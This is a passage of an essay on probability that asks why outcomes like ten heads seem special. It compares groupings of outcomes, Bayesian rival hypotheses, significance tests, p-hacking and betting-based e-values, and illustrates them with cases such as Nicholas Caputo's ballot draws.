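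The answer can be different for things other than coins. A commenter on *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, the next post in the LessWrong series, mentions Bose statistics, which apply to certain identical particles in quantum physics. It makes no sense to ask which of these particles is in which state, and the equally probable cases are the possible counts of particles in each state. If ten coins behaved like that, each number of heads from zero to ten would have a probability of 1/11. Ten heads would be as common as five and would surprise nobody. We know from experiments, including simple coin tosses, that some particles follow this rule and coins do not.

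The trial also has to be specified. The same post discusses a machine, imagined by Berry Groisman, that repeatedly tosses a fair coin and adds one green ball to a box for heads or two red balls for tails. The probability of green is 1/2 if the trial is a toss, because about half of the tosses add a green ball, and 1/3 if the trial is a draw from the full box, because about a third of the balls are green. Groisman meant this as a model of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether a sleeper wakes once or twice. At least for his machine, the probability of green isn't arbitrary once we specify the trial, though one commenter on the Sleeping Beauty problem concluded that probabilities "depend on arbitrary division of outcomes".

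Experiments don't settle which way of grouping outcomes to use. Suppose two people agree that a coin is fair, but one counts heads while the other counts the tosses that match HHTHTTHTTH. They would accept the same odds on every bet, and everything they report is true. If they disagree about which result would be surprising, tossing the coin another million times will not show who is right. The coin's symmetry is a good reason to give every sequence the same probability, but not to sort the sequences by the number of heads.

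### What a justified grouping would need

A justified grouping can't be based on the result. Someone who picks a partition after the tosses can always put the actual sequence in a cell of its own and be surprised every time, whereas a sequence chosen in advance comes up once in 1,024 trials on average.

Suppose Alice seals a prediction in an envelope and then tosses a fair coin ten times. Whatever she wrote, the probability that the tosses match it exactly is 1/1024, and we would rightly be astonished if they did. Now suppose she wrote HHTHTTHTTH and tossed ten heads. If we read heads as 1 and tails as 0 in binary, her prediction is 841 and the result is 1023. The result exceeds the prediction by 182, and a difference of exactly 182 was no more probable beforehand than a perfect match. Nobody would be impressed, because every result gives some difference and we chose this one after seeing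 the result.

Alice's success would be surprising because she predicted the result, but most people who are startled by ten sixes never predicted them. They have to claim that ten sixes should have had its own cell before anyone rolled. The fair model can't support that claim, because it equally supports the relabelled claim that 3162441532 should have had its own cell. The support has to come from some other fact that was true whatever the dice showed, such as who owned the winning ticket in Lange's lottery, or that dice can be loaded to favour a single face.

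The rules of a game could also be such a fact. If a casino pays a jackpot for 3162441532 and nothing for ten sixes, its managers have a good reason to put 3162441532 in a cell of its own.

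## Do rival explanations show which outcomes are special?

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, just before he defines extraordinary events as those that belong to a small class, Laplace gives a different reason for suspecting regular results. He imagines letters lying on a table in an order that spells Constantinople. He says this order is as possible as any other, but we judge that it isn't due to chance. Since people use the word, a person is far more likely than chance to have arranged the letters. If no language used it, we wouldn't suspect any particular cause.

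The fourteen letters of Constantinople can form 3,632,428,800 different arrangements. A random shuffle is as likely to produce "Constantinople" as "tonpcinaslteno", each with a probability of about 1 in 3.6 billion. But a person trying to make a word from those letters would almost certainly make Constantinople, and would have no reason to make "tonpcinaslteno".

Grouping compares the probabilities of different results under the hypothesis of chance, while Laplace compares the probability of a single result under two hypotheses. He therefore doesn't need to group the word with other arrangements, and it doesn't matter that all the arrangements are equally probable by chance.

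Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact. If P(A | B) is the probability of A given B, then

P(rival | data) / P(fair | data) = [P(data | rival) / P(data | fair)] × [P(rival) / P(fair)].

The left side gives the odds between the two hypotheses after we see the data. On the right, the first ratio is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the rival makes the data than the fair model does. The second is the prior odds, the odds before we see the data. Laplace used both parts when he multiplied the probability that a cause would produce the event by "the possibility of the cause itself". Griffiths, Kemp and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian models of cognition*, use the example of a coughing friend to show why both are necessary. Lung cancer would make a cough probable but is rare, and stomach flu is common but seldom causes coughing. A cold is the best guess because it is common and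 also makes people cough.

They also describe a box with two coins, one fair and one that lands heads 90% of the time. You pick a coin at random and toss it ten times. If you get ten heads, the odds are about 357 to 1 that you picked the biased coin. If you get HHTHTHTTHT, the odds are about 165 to 1 that you picked the fair one. The fair coin gives both sequences a probability of 1/1024, so the odds differ only because the biased coin gives the first a probability of about 0.35 and the second about 0.000006.

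### A coin with an unknown bias

People who suspect a coin rarely know how biased it might be. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, considered a rival hypothesis on which the probability of heads, p, could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The probability of an exact sequence with h heads in n tosses is then the average of pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ over all values of p:

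∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ dp = 1 / ((n + 1) × C(n, h)),

where C(n, h) is the number of sequences of n tosses that have h heads.

We can get the same result without calculus. Suppose we pick a random number between 0 and 1 as the coin's bias, then pick another for each toss and call the toss heads if its number is below the bias. The bias is equally likely to be the smallest of these n + 1 numbers, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so every number of heads from 0 to n has a probability of 1/(n + 1). Sequences with the same number of heads are equally probable whatever the bias, so each of the C(n, h) sequences with h heads gets an equal share of that probability.

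The fair model gives every sequence a probability of 1/2ⁿ. The likelihood ratio in favour of the unknown bias is therefore

2ⁿ / ((n + 1) × C(n, h)) = 1 / ((n + 1) × P(h heads | fair)).

For ten heads the ratio is 1024/11, or about 93. For HHTHTTHTTH it is 1024/(11 × 252), or about 0.37, which favours the fair coin by 2.7 to 1.

The usual answer to the puzzle also relies on P(h heads | fair), the probability of the macrostate, but it gets there by choosing to group sequences by their number of heads. Here we started with exact sequences, and the head count appeared in the result because, under the rival hypothesis, the same bias acts on every toss. Griffiths and Tenenbaum, who meant the formula as a model of which sequences people call random, note that it essentially measures how many sequences share the same number of heads.

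In *Subjective randomness as statistical inference*, Griffiths, Daniels and colleagues compare four heads in four tosses with a jumbled sequence of 23 tosses that has fifteen heads. A fair coin gives four heads out of four with a probability of 0.063, and fifteen out of 23 with a probability of 0.058. The jumble looks more random, although it belongs to the less probable macrostate. With more tosses there are more possible head counts, so each one tends to be less probable. The likelihood ratio allows for this through the factor n + 1, which is the number of possible head counts. The ratio is 3.2 for the four heads, which counts slightly against fairness, and 0.71 for the jumble, which counts slightly in favour.

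An explanation with an adjustable bias is not always better supported than a fair coin, even though some value of p, the probability of heads, fits almost any sequence better than 1/2 does. For example, HHTHTTHHHT has six heads and is about 1.2 times as probable when p is 0.6 as it is with a fair coin. But Griffiths and colleagues point out that it is less probable than under the fair model if p is below 0.5 or above about 0.69. Its average probability over all values of p is 0.44 times its probability under the fair model, so the fair coin is better supported. With eight heads out of ten, the average favours the unknown bias by about 2 to 1.

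It is odd to expect a coin whose bias could be anything at all. Suppose instead that the coin is probably very close to fair, as if we had already seen it land heads 1,000 times and tails 1,000 times. The head count is still the right summary, but the ratio for ten heads drops from 93 to about 1.02. Because a slight bias barely makes ten heads more likely, the suspicion has to come from the possibility of something more extreme, such as a trick coin.

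### Loaded dice

A loaded die has six unknown probabilities, one for each face. If every combination that adds up to 1 is equally likely, all 3,003 possible sets of face counts for ten rolls are equally probable, and the sequences within each set share its probability equally. No other sequence has the same counts as ten sixes, so ten sixes has a probability of 1/3,003, compared with 1/60,466,176 for a fair die. The likelihood ratio is about 20,000 to 1 in favour of the loaded die. The sequence 3162441532 shares its counts with 226,799 others, so its ratio is about 11 to 1 in favour of the fair die.

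The outcomes group differently if we are unsure only about the probability of a six. Suppose it could be anything from 0 to 1, and the other five faces share the rest equally. Then only the number of sixes matters. The ratio for ten sixes rises to about 5.5 million. The ratio for ten ones is only 0.56, although both runs have a ratio of 20,000 when any face might be loaded. Ten rolls without a six are fairly common with a fair die, and under this rival a one is no more likely than a two, three, four or five.

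### When the order of the tosses matters

A summary of the data is a sufficient statistic for a set of hypotheses if, once we know the summary, the remaining details have the same probabilities under every hypothesis. The number of heads is sufficient for comparing coins that have a constant bias and independent tosses. If such a coin lands heads five times out of ten, all 252 orders are equally probable whatever the bias, so the order can't help us tell one bias from another. Reporting "five heads" instead of the exact sequence multiplies the probability of the data by 252 under every hypothesis, so this factor cancels in the likelihood ratio.

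In a review of the philosopher Ian Hacking's book *The Logic of Statistical Inference*, Barnard (1972) imagines an observer who can't see the individual tosses, only a counter that adds 1 for each head. This observer loses no information about how biased the coin is. A worse counter might show only whether the number of heads is even. In ten tosses, a fair coin gives an even number of heads half of the time, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time does so about 55% of the time. After ten heads, this counter gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1 in favor of the biased coin, compared with 357 from the full sequence.

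A grouping is harmless, then, if it keeps the information that distinguishes the hypotheses. The coarsest harmless grouping puts two sequences in the same cell whenever they give the same likelihood ratios between all the hypotheses. If we only want to know whether a coin is fair or has two heads, this grouping has two cells, one for ten heads and one for everything else. If the coin might have any bias, there are eleven cells, one for each number of heads. So the fair model supplies a grouping only when combined with a list of rivals, which we can make before anyone tosses a coin.

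The list of rival explanations has to include the right ones. HTHTHTHTHT has five heads, so its likelihood ratio for an unknown bias over a fair coin is 0.37, the same as for HHTHTTHTTH. But suppose a coin is equally likely to start with heads or tails, and each later toss has a 90% chance of landing on the opposite side from the one before. It produces HTHTHTHTHT with probability 1/2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.19, which is 198 times the probability under the fair model. Recording only the number of heads would lose this evidence.

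Griffiths and colleagues describe a family of coins in which each toss depends on the one before. If the probability of switching between heads and tails is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the number of switches becomes the right summary, for the same reason that the number of heads was earlier. The table gives the likelihood ratios against a fair coin for this rival and two others. The last column is for a coin with an unknown tendency to match HHTHTTHTTH, toss by toss.

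| Sequence | Unknown bias towards heads | Unknown tendency to switch | Unknown tendency to match HHTHTTHTTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHHHHHHH | 93 | 51 | 0.37 |
| HTHTHTHTHT | 0.37 | 51 | 0.44 |
| HHHHHTTTTT | 0.37 | 5.7 | 0.44 |
| HHTHTTHTTH | 0.37 | 0.61 | 93 |

The last column restores the symmetry between heads and matches, and is mathematically as good as the first. But we know of no ordinary defect that would make a coin favour heads on some tosses and tails on others in this particular order.

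The danger of a bad summary is more obvious with longer sequences. Plus, an online mathematics magazine, describes a professor who challenges students to write down 36 heads and tails by any method and claims to be able to tell which sequences are random. Eighteen heads followed by eighteen tails would pass a rule that accepts any sequence with between 15 and 21 heads. The head count favours a fair coin over an unknown bias by about 5 to 1, but the number of switches between heads and tails favours an unknown tendency to switch over a fair coin by about 27 million to 1.

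According to the requirement of total evidence, we should judge hypotheses by everything we know, not by a selected part of it. Someone who watches HTHTHTHTHT and then assesses the coin only by its five heads breaks this rule. Barnard's observer doesn't, because their only evidence is the five heads on the counter, and they would be right to find nothing suspicious. A sufficient statistic lets us discard details without breaking the rule, but only for the hypotheses we have in mind. If someone later thinks of a new rival, we may need the exact sequence.

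In *Should you believe that this coin is fair?*, Bialek (2005) points out that a fair coin gives every sequence the same probability, so a sequence can change our confidence in fairness only through the probabilities that the alternatives give it. If the alternative is a bias that drifts over time, the suspicious sequences are mostly those with too many long runs. If the alternative is a correlation between neighbouring tosses, sequences with too many repetitions or too many alternations can look suspicious.

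Considering more rivals can produce more false positives. Bialek shows that an observer who looks for drifting biases of unknown strength will often find them in random sequences. In one example, an observer who expects only about a tenth of sequences to be random would misjudge about a quarter of the random ones, even with 10,000 events to examine.

### A rival for every sequence

If we allow any rival hypothesis, we can find one that makes any sequence look suspicious. Suppose that after HHTHTTHTTH somebody suggests the coin was rigged to give exactly this sequence. That hypothesis gives the result a probability of 1, so its likelihood ratio against a fair coin is 1,024. This is much higher than the ratio of 93 for ten heads when the rival hypothesis was an unknown bias.

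Barnard used this kind of rival against Hacking, who had written that we should reject a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. Barnard replied that there is always such a rival, namely "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

The statistician Richard Royall accepted a similar consequence for playing cards, as *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) recounts. Suppose you turn over the top card of a shuffled pack and find the ace of diamonds. According to the law of likelihood, evidence supports whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. The ace therefore supports the hypothesis that all 52 cards are aces of diamonds over the hypothesis that the pack is normal, by a factor of 52. Any other card would have given the same support to the hypothesis that the pack held 52 copies of that card.

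*St. Augustine's question* (2022) concludes that the law of likelihood always counts against randomness if we ask whether anything is random at all. It adds that statisticians already know this and correct for it, for example by using prior probabilities. *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'* (2015) disputes the claim that the evidence must always favor hypotheses that rule out randomness, and attributes it to a misunderstanding of what the likelihood principle covers or to a badly specified model. *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* objects to using prior beliefs to correct for the problem, because the law was supposed to determine what the evidence shows.

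That complaint applies to the law of likelihood, but Bayes' rule includes prior probabilities. Suppose we think a coin might be rigged to give one exact sequence of ten tosses, but we have no idea which, so we divide the probability of rigging evenly among the 1,024 possible sequences. If the coin is rigged, the probability of HHTHTTHTTH is then 1/1024, the same as if the coin is fair. The likelihood ratio between "rigged somehow" and "fair" is 1, so neither this result nor ten heads is evidence about whether the coin was rigged.

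Now suppose we think anyone who rigged the coin would have chosen all heads half of the time, and would otherwise have been equally likely to choose any of the other 1,023 sequences. The likelihood ratio rises to 512 for ten heads and falls to about 0.5 for every other sequence, including HHTHTTHTTH.

A rival's probabilities for the 1,024 sequences must add up to 1, so it can make some sequences more probable than the fair model does only by making others less probable. Its likelihood ratios therefore average exactly 1, and at most one sequence in a hundred can have a ratio of 100 or more. If we choose the rival before seeing the result, this limits how many outcomes it can make special, but it doesn't determine which ones.

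### Has the specialness only moved?

Ten heads scored 512 because we gave all heads half of the probability of rigging. If we had given that half to HHTHTTHTTH, the two sequences would have swapped scores, and Bayes' rule would have applied just as well. So we seem to have only moved the arbitrary choice from the partition to the prior.

In *A strike against a striking principle*, Baras (2019) replies by appealing to what we know about coins, dice and people. He says that natural constraints often produce simple patterns, and that people who manipulate things tend to produce results that matter to people. If an ordinary-looking die keeps landing on six, it may have a weight inside. We have no comparable reason to expect an abnormal die or coin to favour one particular jumbled sequence.

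The unequal prior has a reasonable defence. The weight in a loaded die stays in the same place from one roll to the next, so it favours the same face each time. A two-headed coin lands heads on every toss because both sides are heads. Cheats also have a motive to favour sixes, which win in many games. These facts were true before anyone rolled, and we could check them by cutting open loaded dice or by asking cheats how they work. We had no such support for choosing to count heads instead of matches.

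Baras tests the reply with a die that lands 621626526626412 in fifteen rolls. An invisible being who controls the die and likes this sequence would explain the result perfectly. The likelihood ratio in the being's favour is 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion. But there are equally many possible sequences, and we have no more reason to believe in a being who likes this one than in a being who likes any other. If we divide our belief in such beings evenly among the sequences, the number of sequences cancels the likelihood ratio.

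A rival explanation can be imprecise. Baras imagines an ordinary-looking coin that strictly alternates between heads and tails for a hundred tosses. We don't know what mechanism could cause this, but we can still suspect that there is one. Suppose the initial odds are a million to one that the coin and the tosses are ordinary, and that if they aren't, the probability of this exact sequence is only one in a billion billion. If they are ordinary, its probability is about 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰. The likelihood ratio in favor of the rival is therefore more than a trillion, and the final odds are more than a million to one that the coin or the tosses aren't ordinary.

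The defence is weaker when it depends on the word "simple". We know from experience that loaded dice repeat a face, but it is harder to say what we have learned about simple patterns in general, or which patterns count as simple. The prior also depends on what the observer knows. Someone who had never heard of Constantinople would see only a jumble of letters on Laplace's table, and would be right not to suspect that they spelled a word. On this account, an outcome is special only to someone who knows of a believable way it could have come about.

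### How suspicious should ten heads make us?

Suppose one coin in a million has two heads and the rest are fair. We pick a coin at random and toss it without inspecting it. The prior odds that it has two heads are 1 to 999,999. A two-headed coin always lands heads, twice as often as a fair coin, so each head doubles the odds, and a single tail reduces them to zero.

After ten heads, the odds that the coin is two-headed are 1,024 to 999,999, or a probability of about 1 in 978. That is roughly a thousand times higher than before the flips, but the coin is still almost certainly fair. After twenty heads, the odds are 1,048,576 to 999,999, and the probability is about 51%. After thirty, it is about 99.9%.

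Suspicion grows faster with dice than with coins, because each six multiplies the odds of a trick die by six, while each head only doubles the odds of a trick coin. If one die in a million always lands on six and the rest are fair, the probability that we have the trick die is about 98% after ten sixes in a row.

We can also run the calculation backwards to find the prior. Somebody who thinks a two-headed coin is as likely as a fair one after ten heads must have given the two-headed coin a prior probability of about one in a thousand. That prior might be reasonable in a magician's house but too high for a coin from a shop. Two people can therefore agree about the likelihood ratio and still disagree about whether to be suspicious.

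If we are completely certain that the coin and the tosses are fair, every rival explanation has a prior probability of zero, and no number of heads can raise it. Ten heads, like HHTHTTHTTH, then give us no reason to suspect anything. This agrees with Smith's view that nothing fair coins do should surprise us, although some philosophers, including Paul Horwich, have used rival hypotheses to explain when surprise is reasonable. In real life we are almost never that certain. Stoppard's characters see 92 heads in a row. Even if the prior probability of two-headed coins were one in a billion billion, that run would raise the odds in their favour to more than four billion to one.

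Testing a hypothesis with Bayes' rule requires at least a vague rival hypothesis. But Barnard noted that scientists often have only one hypothesis and want to know whether it fits the data so badly that they should start thinking of another. He thought theories based on comparing likelihoods did not deal with this situation satisfactorily.

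## How do statistical tests decide which results count as extreme?

Significance tests are the standard tool for someone in the position Barnard described, who has a single hypothesis and suspects that the data fit it badly. The tester calculates the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if the hypothesis is true, and doubts the hypothesis if that probability is very small. To test a coin this way, the tester has to rank the possible results from ordinary to extreme. The hypothesis that the coin is fair doesn't provide a ranking, because it gives every sequence the same probability.

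### Naming an event in advance

These tests build on an older idea about small probabilities. Jacob Bernoulli argued in 1713 that we should treat a sufficiently probable event as certain, and he wanted magistrates to decide whether 99% or 99.9% was enough. The French mathematician Augustin Cournot went further in 1843. He seems to have been the first to say that probability theory has meaning for the real world only because it rules out events of vanishingly small probability, according to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006).

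Cournot's principle, in its strong form, is that an event of very small probability, named in advance, will not happen in a single trial. Kolmogorov's rule about practical certainty is a version of it. As for how small the probability must be, the mathematician Émile Borel thought 10⁻⁶ was negligible on a human scale, 10⁻¹⁵ on a terrestrial scale and 10⁻⁵⁰ on a cosmic scale. The probability of ten sixes in a row is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, which by Borel's standards is negligible for one person rolling one die but not for all the dice on Earth.

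Without the words "named in advance", the principle would exclude every sequence of 100 tosses, as the physicist's rule against probabilities of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ did. Naming an event in advance helps because it limits how many chances a person has to be right. Someone who names ten heads before tossing a fair coin ten times will be right about once in 1,024 attempts, but would be right every time if they named all 1,024 sequences.

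*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* reverses the principle to get a test: if the named event happens, we reject the hypothesis that made it so improbable. Shafer (2026) recounts one of the earliest arguments of this kind in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*. John Arbuthnot found that boys had outnumbered girls among London births for 82 years in a row, and concluded that divine providence, not chance, governed the ratio. If each year were equally likely to favour either sex, the probability of 82 years in favour of boys would be about 1 in 4.8 × 10²⁴. That is a good reason to reject even odds, but a slightly higher chance of a boy at each birth would explain the run as well as providence does.

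### Adding up a tail

A result isn't necessarily extreme just because its cell has a small probability, since even the most probable cell can be improbable when there are many cells. If we toss a fair coin a million times, the most probable number of heads is 500,000, but the probability of getting exactly that many is only about 0.0008.

Testers avoid this problem by adding up the probabilities of many cells. They first choose a test statistic T, a number computed from the data that ranks the cells from least to most extreme. If the actual data give the value t, then

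p-value = P(T ≥ t),

where the probability assumes that the hypothesis is true. The p-value therefore covers the cell that occurred and every cell that ranks as at least equally extreme. For ten tosses, T might be the distance between the number of heads and five. Eight heads are three away from five, so the tail consists of 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 heads. These cells contain 112 of the 1,024 sequences, and the p-value is about 0.11. For ten heads, the tail contains only ten heads and ten tails, so the p-value is 2/1024, or about 0.002.

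Shafer traces the method to nineteenth-century Laplacean statistics. In 1826, Joseph Fourier published a table of error limits for probabilities from 1 in 2 down to 1 in 20,000, and he treated the last as practical certainty. R. A. Fisher was far less strict. In his 1925 handbook, he used tail probabilities for many kinds of data and called 5% a "convenient" limit for judging a result significant.

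If we fix the statistic before tossing the coin, a fair coin gives a p-value of 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. This holds for any statistic, so it doesn't help us choose one. The table gives p-values for four sequences under four different rankings. A switch is a toss that differs from the one before, and the last column is based on the number of tosses that match HHTHTTHTTH.

| Sequence | Heads far from five | Many switches | Few switches | Matches far from five |
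|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHHHHHHHHH | 0.002 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| HTHTHTHTHT | 1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.75 |
| HHHHHTTTTT | 1 | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| HHTHTTHTTH | 1 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.002 |

HTHTHTHTHT has exactly five heads. Every possible sequence has a head count at least that far from five, so the p-value by head count is 1, the highest possible. But HTHTHTHTHT also switches between heads and tails nine times, the maximum, and only one other sequence does that, so its p-value by number of switches is 2/1024. If we treat both very many and very few switches as extreme, the p-value doubles to about 0.004, because all heads and all tails, which have no switches, are also included.

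### Using an alternative to choose the ranking

Fisher left the choice of statistic largely to the researcher's judgement, but Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule for it. *Null hypothesis significance tests* (2014) explains that they thought nobody should test a hypothesis without at least one plausible alternative in mind. We can then compare tests by their power, the probability of rejecting the hypothesis when the alternative is true.

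Suppose we reject fairness if a coin gives nine or ten heads in ten tosses. Eleven sequences meet this condition, so the probability of a false alarm is 11/1024, or about 1.1%. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the probability of rejecting fairness is about 74%. Now suppose we instead reject fairness if at least nine of the ten tosses match the sequence HHTHTTHTTH. Eleven sequences also meet this condition, so the false-alarm rate is still 1.1%, but the test's power against the 90% coin is only about 0.03%. The two rules are equally likely to reject a fair coin, but the first is nearly 2,700 times as likely to detect the biased one.

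Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that when both hypotheses give exact probabilities, a test that ranks results by their likelihood ratio has at least as much power as any other test with the same false-alarm rate. Such a test ranks sequences by the number of heads if the alternative hypothesis is a coin that favours heads, and by the number of switches if it is a coin that tends to land on the opposite side from the previous toss.

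The result doesn't settle how to rank outcomes when the alternative is vague. If a coin might favour either side, the best ranking for detecting a bias towards heads treats ten tails as the least extreme outcome, and the best ranking for detecting a bias towards tails treats ten heads that way. Testers usually compromise by counting both as extreme, which gives up some power in each direction. When people disagree about which alternatives are plausible, they are having the same disagreement about rival explanations that Bayesians have about priors.

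### Choosing the statistic after seeing the data

The guarantee about false alarms holds only if we choose the rejection region before looking at the data. *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets* (2021) points out that a researcher who looks first can usually draw the region around the observed result and little else, and so claim as much confidence as they like. Egon Pearson and a colleague had already warned in 1936 that anyone who studies a sample closely will almost always find something in it that looks unusual, even when the hypothesis is correct.

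Cournot had described the problem in 1843. Statisticians of his day compared the share of boys in different groups of births, such as legitimate and illegitimate ones. Cournot noted that they could also sort births by season, birth order, or the parents' age, profession, wealth or religion. The more groupings they tried, the more likely chance alone was to produce a striking difference in at least one of them. The public saw only the grouping that showed such a difference, so it had no way to judge the result.

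If a researcher runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level and there is nothing to find, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Green, Gill and colleagues (2022) give an example with dates in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?*. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the probability that eight or more fall on a particular day is less than 1%, but the probability that this happens on at least one day is more than 93%.

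Researchers can have this problem even if they run only one test. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the term "garden of forking paths" for cases where a researcher makes reasonable choices in response to the data, but would have made different choices if the data had been different. Suppose Alice tosses a coin ten times and picks the statistic that seems most relevant. She counts heads if she gets ten heads or ten tails, and she counts switches if heads and tails strictly alternate. In either case, she calculates a single p-value of 0.002 and reports it honestly. But four sequences would have led her to report that value, so her actual false-alarm rate is 4/1024, twice what she reports. If she also allows herself to count matches with any sequence she likes, she can report 0.002 every time.

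Physicists call a related problem the look-elsewhere effect. Someone searching for a new particle often doesn't know its mass, so a random bump at any mass in the search range could look like a discovery. When the ATLAS collaboration at CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012, the probability of a random bump that large at that mass was about two in a billion. Allowing for a bump anywhere in the range they searched raised that probability roughly a hundredfold, but it was still small enough to claim a discovery.

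Weather researchers had run into the same problem a century earlier while looking for cycles in rainfall and temperature. In a random series, the probability that a given frequency looks at least h times as strong as expected is e⁻ʰ. For h = 5, this is about 0.7%. But if someone checks 100 independent frequencies and reports the strongest, it has about a 49% chance of reaching that level. The meteorologist Gilbert Walker pointed this out in 1914 and raised it again in 1922 against William Beveridge, who thought he had found cycles in rainfall and wheat prices. Beveridge accepted the principle but changed the assumptions in Walker's calculation so that his own cycles still passed the test.

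### What the remedies cost

One remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by that number, so someone running twenty tests would require a p-value of 0.25% or less in each to keep the overall false-alarm rate below 5%. This stricter threshold also misses more real effects. For a typical test, a real effect that has an 80% chance of passing at the 5% level has only about a 41% chance at 0.25%.

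The correction also requires us to know how many tests there were. This is easy if twenty comparisons were planned, but much harder if, as Cournot complained, the discarded groupings have left no trace. In 1936 Fisher gave rougher advice. He suggested that a stricter level such as 0.1% was useful when a test was the most favourable of several that the researcher might equally well have chosen.

Another remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis, test statistic and analysis method before they collect the data. This removes the forking paths but makes it harder to learn from surprises. Someone who registers only a head count and then sees HTHTHTHTHT has to report a p-value of 1. They can describe the alternation as a discovery, but they need new tosses to test it.

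New tosses are easy to make, but there may be no way to repeat an election or an epidemic. The statistician John Tukey proposed calling the search for patterns in data exploratory and the testing of those patterns on new data confirmatory, and not relying on exploratory findings until later studies had confirmed them. Shafer observes that researchers' academic careers have not benefited from work they label exploratory.

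Preregistration makes a test valid, but the test may still not be a sensible one. Someone could register a count of matches with HHTHTTHTTH, and their false-alarm rate would be exactly what they stated. Preregistration also can't explain why ten sixes startle people who registered nothing, unless something else, such as a short description, can substitute for naming the event in advance.

### Bets at fair odds

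Some statisticians now prefer to measure evidence with bets. A bettor starts with $1 and bets against a hypothesis at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. The e-value is the amount of money the bettor ends up with. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) formally defines an e-value as the value of a function of the data that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

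A fair game can turn $1 into $20 or more with a probability of at most 5%, because otherwise the bettor would have more than $1 on average. So someone who rejects the hypothesis only on reaching $20 will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) applies this to medical trials, where the bettor's wealth after n results is

Eₙ = (1 + λ₁D₁) × (1 + λ₂D₂) × … × (1 + λₙDₙ).

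Here Dᵢ is a result that averages zero if the treatment has no effect, and λᵢ is the fraction of current wealth the bettor stakes on it. The bettor chooses λᵢ before seeing Dᵢ. The trial's statisticians reject the hypothesis of no effect if the bettor's wealth reaches $40, which keeps the false alarm rate below 2.5%.

Suppose a bettor always stakes 80% of their money on heads at even odds. Each head multiplies their money by 1.8 and each tail by 0.2. Ten heads turn $1 into $357, and HHTHTTHTTH turns it into less than a cent. The multipliers are also the likelihood ratios for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time compared with a fair coin, because 0.9/0.5 is 1.8 and 0.1/0.5 is 0.2. Choosing a bet is therefore much like choosing a rival hypothesis.

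A betting slip must state a payout for each possible result, and the results with the same payout form a cell. The slip just described pays according to the number of heads, so it groups sequences by head count. A slip with the whole dollar on HHTHTTHTTH has only two cells, because it pays $1,024 for that sequence and nothing for the others. Both slips are fair because their payouts average $1 over the 1,024 sequences.

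Someone who could fill in the betting slip after the tosses would collect $1,024 every time. *Axioms for validity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the beliefs of a bookmaker who must be willing to take the bet, and no bookmaker would accept a bet chosen after the tosses. Shafer notes that nobody is impressed by a person who points out afterwards which bet would have won. It is easier to overlook the same problem with a p-value, when somebody chose the statistic after seeing the results.

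Betting also allows some changes of plan. Suppose Alice watches four tosses without betting and sees HTHT. She then starts staking 80% of her money on a switch at each toss. If the next six tosses are HTHTHT, her initial $1 grows to $34, enough to reject fairness at the 5% level. If she had bet this way from the second toss, she would have had $198. Her total is smaller because she won nothing on the three switches she saw before she started betting.

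This flexibility usually means weaker evidence from the same data. A bettor who makes $357 from ten heads can claim a p-value of 1/357, or about 0.003, while a test that counts only large numbers of heads as extreme gives 0.001. Like preregistration, the method does not determine which partition to use.

### Nicholas Caputo's ballot draws

Nicholas Caputo was the clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, and a Democrat. Before each election, he drew capsules from a box to decide which party would get the top line of the ballot. By 1984, Democrats had won 40 of 41 draws, and Republicans sued. In *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court put the odds at less than 1 in 50 billion. The judges suggested this figure because neither side had offered one.

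If the two parties have equal chances, all 2⁴¹ sequences of winners are equally probable. Forty-one of them contain exactly one Republican win and one contains none, so the tail has a probability of 42/2⁴¹, or about 1 in 52 billion.

*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* uses Caputo's party affiliation to justify testing whether at most one of his draws went to another party. Nobody had specified that event before his first draw, but his affiliation didn't depend on what he drew, and it gave him a motive to favour Democrats.

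The defence wanted to count only the draws since 1968, when the law on how to conduct them had changed, and to leave out three years in which deputies had drawn. That left 14 Democratic wins in 14 draws, with a probability of 1 in 16,384. The choice of which draws to count changed the probability by a factor of about three million, although both figures look bad for Caputo.

The difference matters if we allow for the look-elsewhere effect. The United States has roughly 3,100 counties. If each had held 14 fair draws between two parties, the chance that one party won every draw in at least one county would be about 32%. With 41 draws each, the chance that at least one county had a result as lopsided as Caputo's, for either party, would be less than 1 in 8 million, so the full record remains extraordinary even after we count every other place where it could have happened.

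The court wrote that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance", but it let the draw stand. The election was over and the trial court had found no evidence of fraud. The judges suggested precautions for future draws, such as letting witnesses watch from close up and not turning away from them.

Rejecting the fair model didn't explain what had happened. In *Ballot Draw Day*, Wildstein (2026) recalls watching the 1984 draw as one of the plaintiffs and suspecting that Caputo had frozen a capsule or marked it with a fingernail. After 1985, Caputo began letting his deputy draw, and the Democrats still got the top line. Wildstein writes that he still doesn't know how either of them did it.

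### Lucia de Berk's shifts

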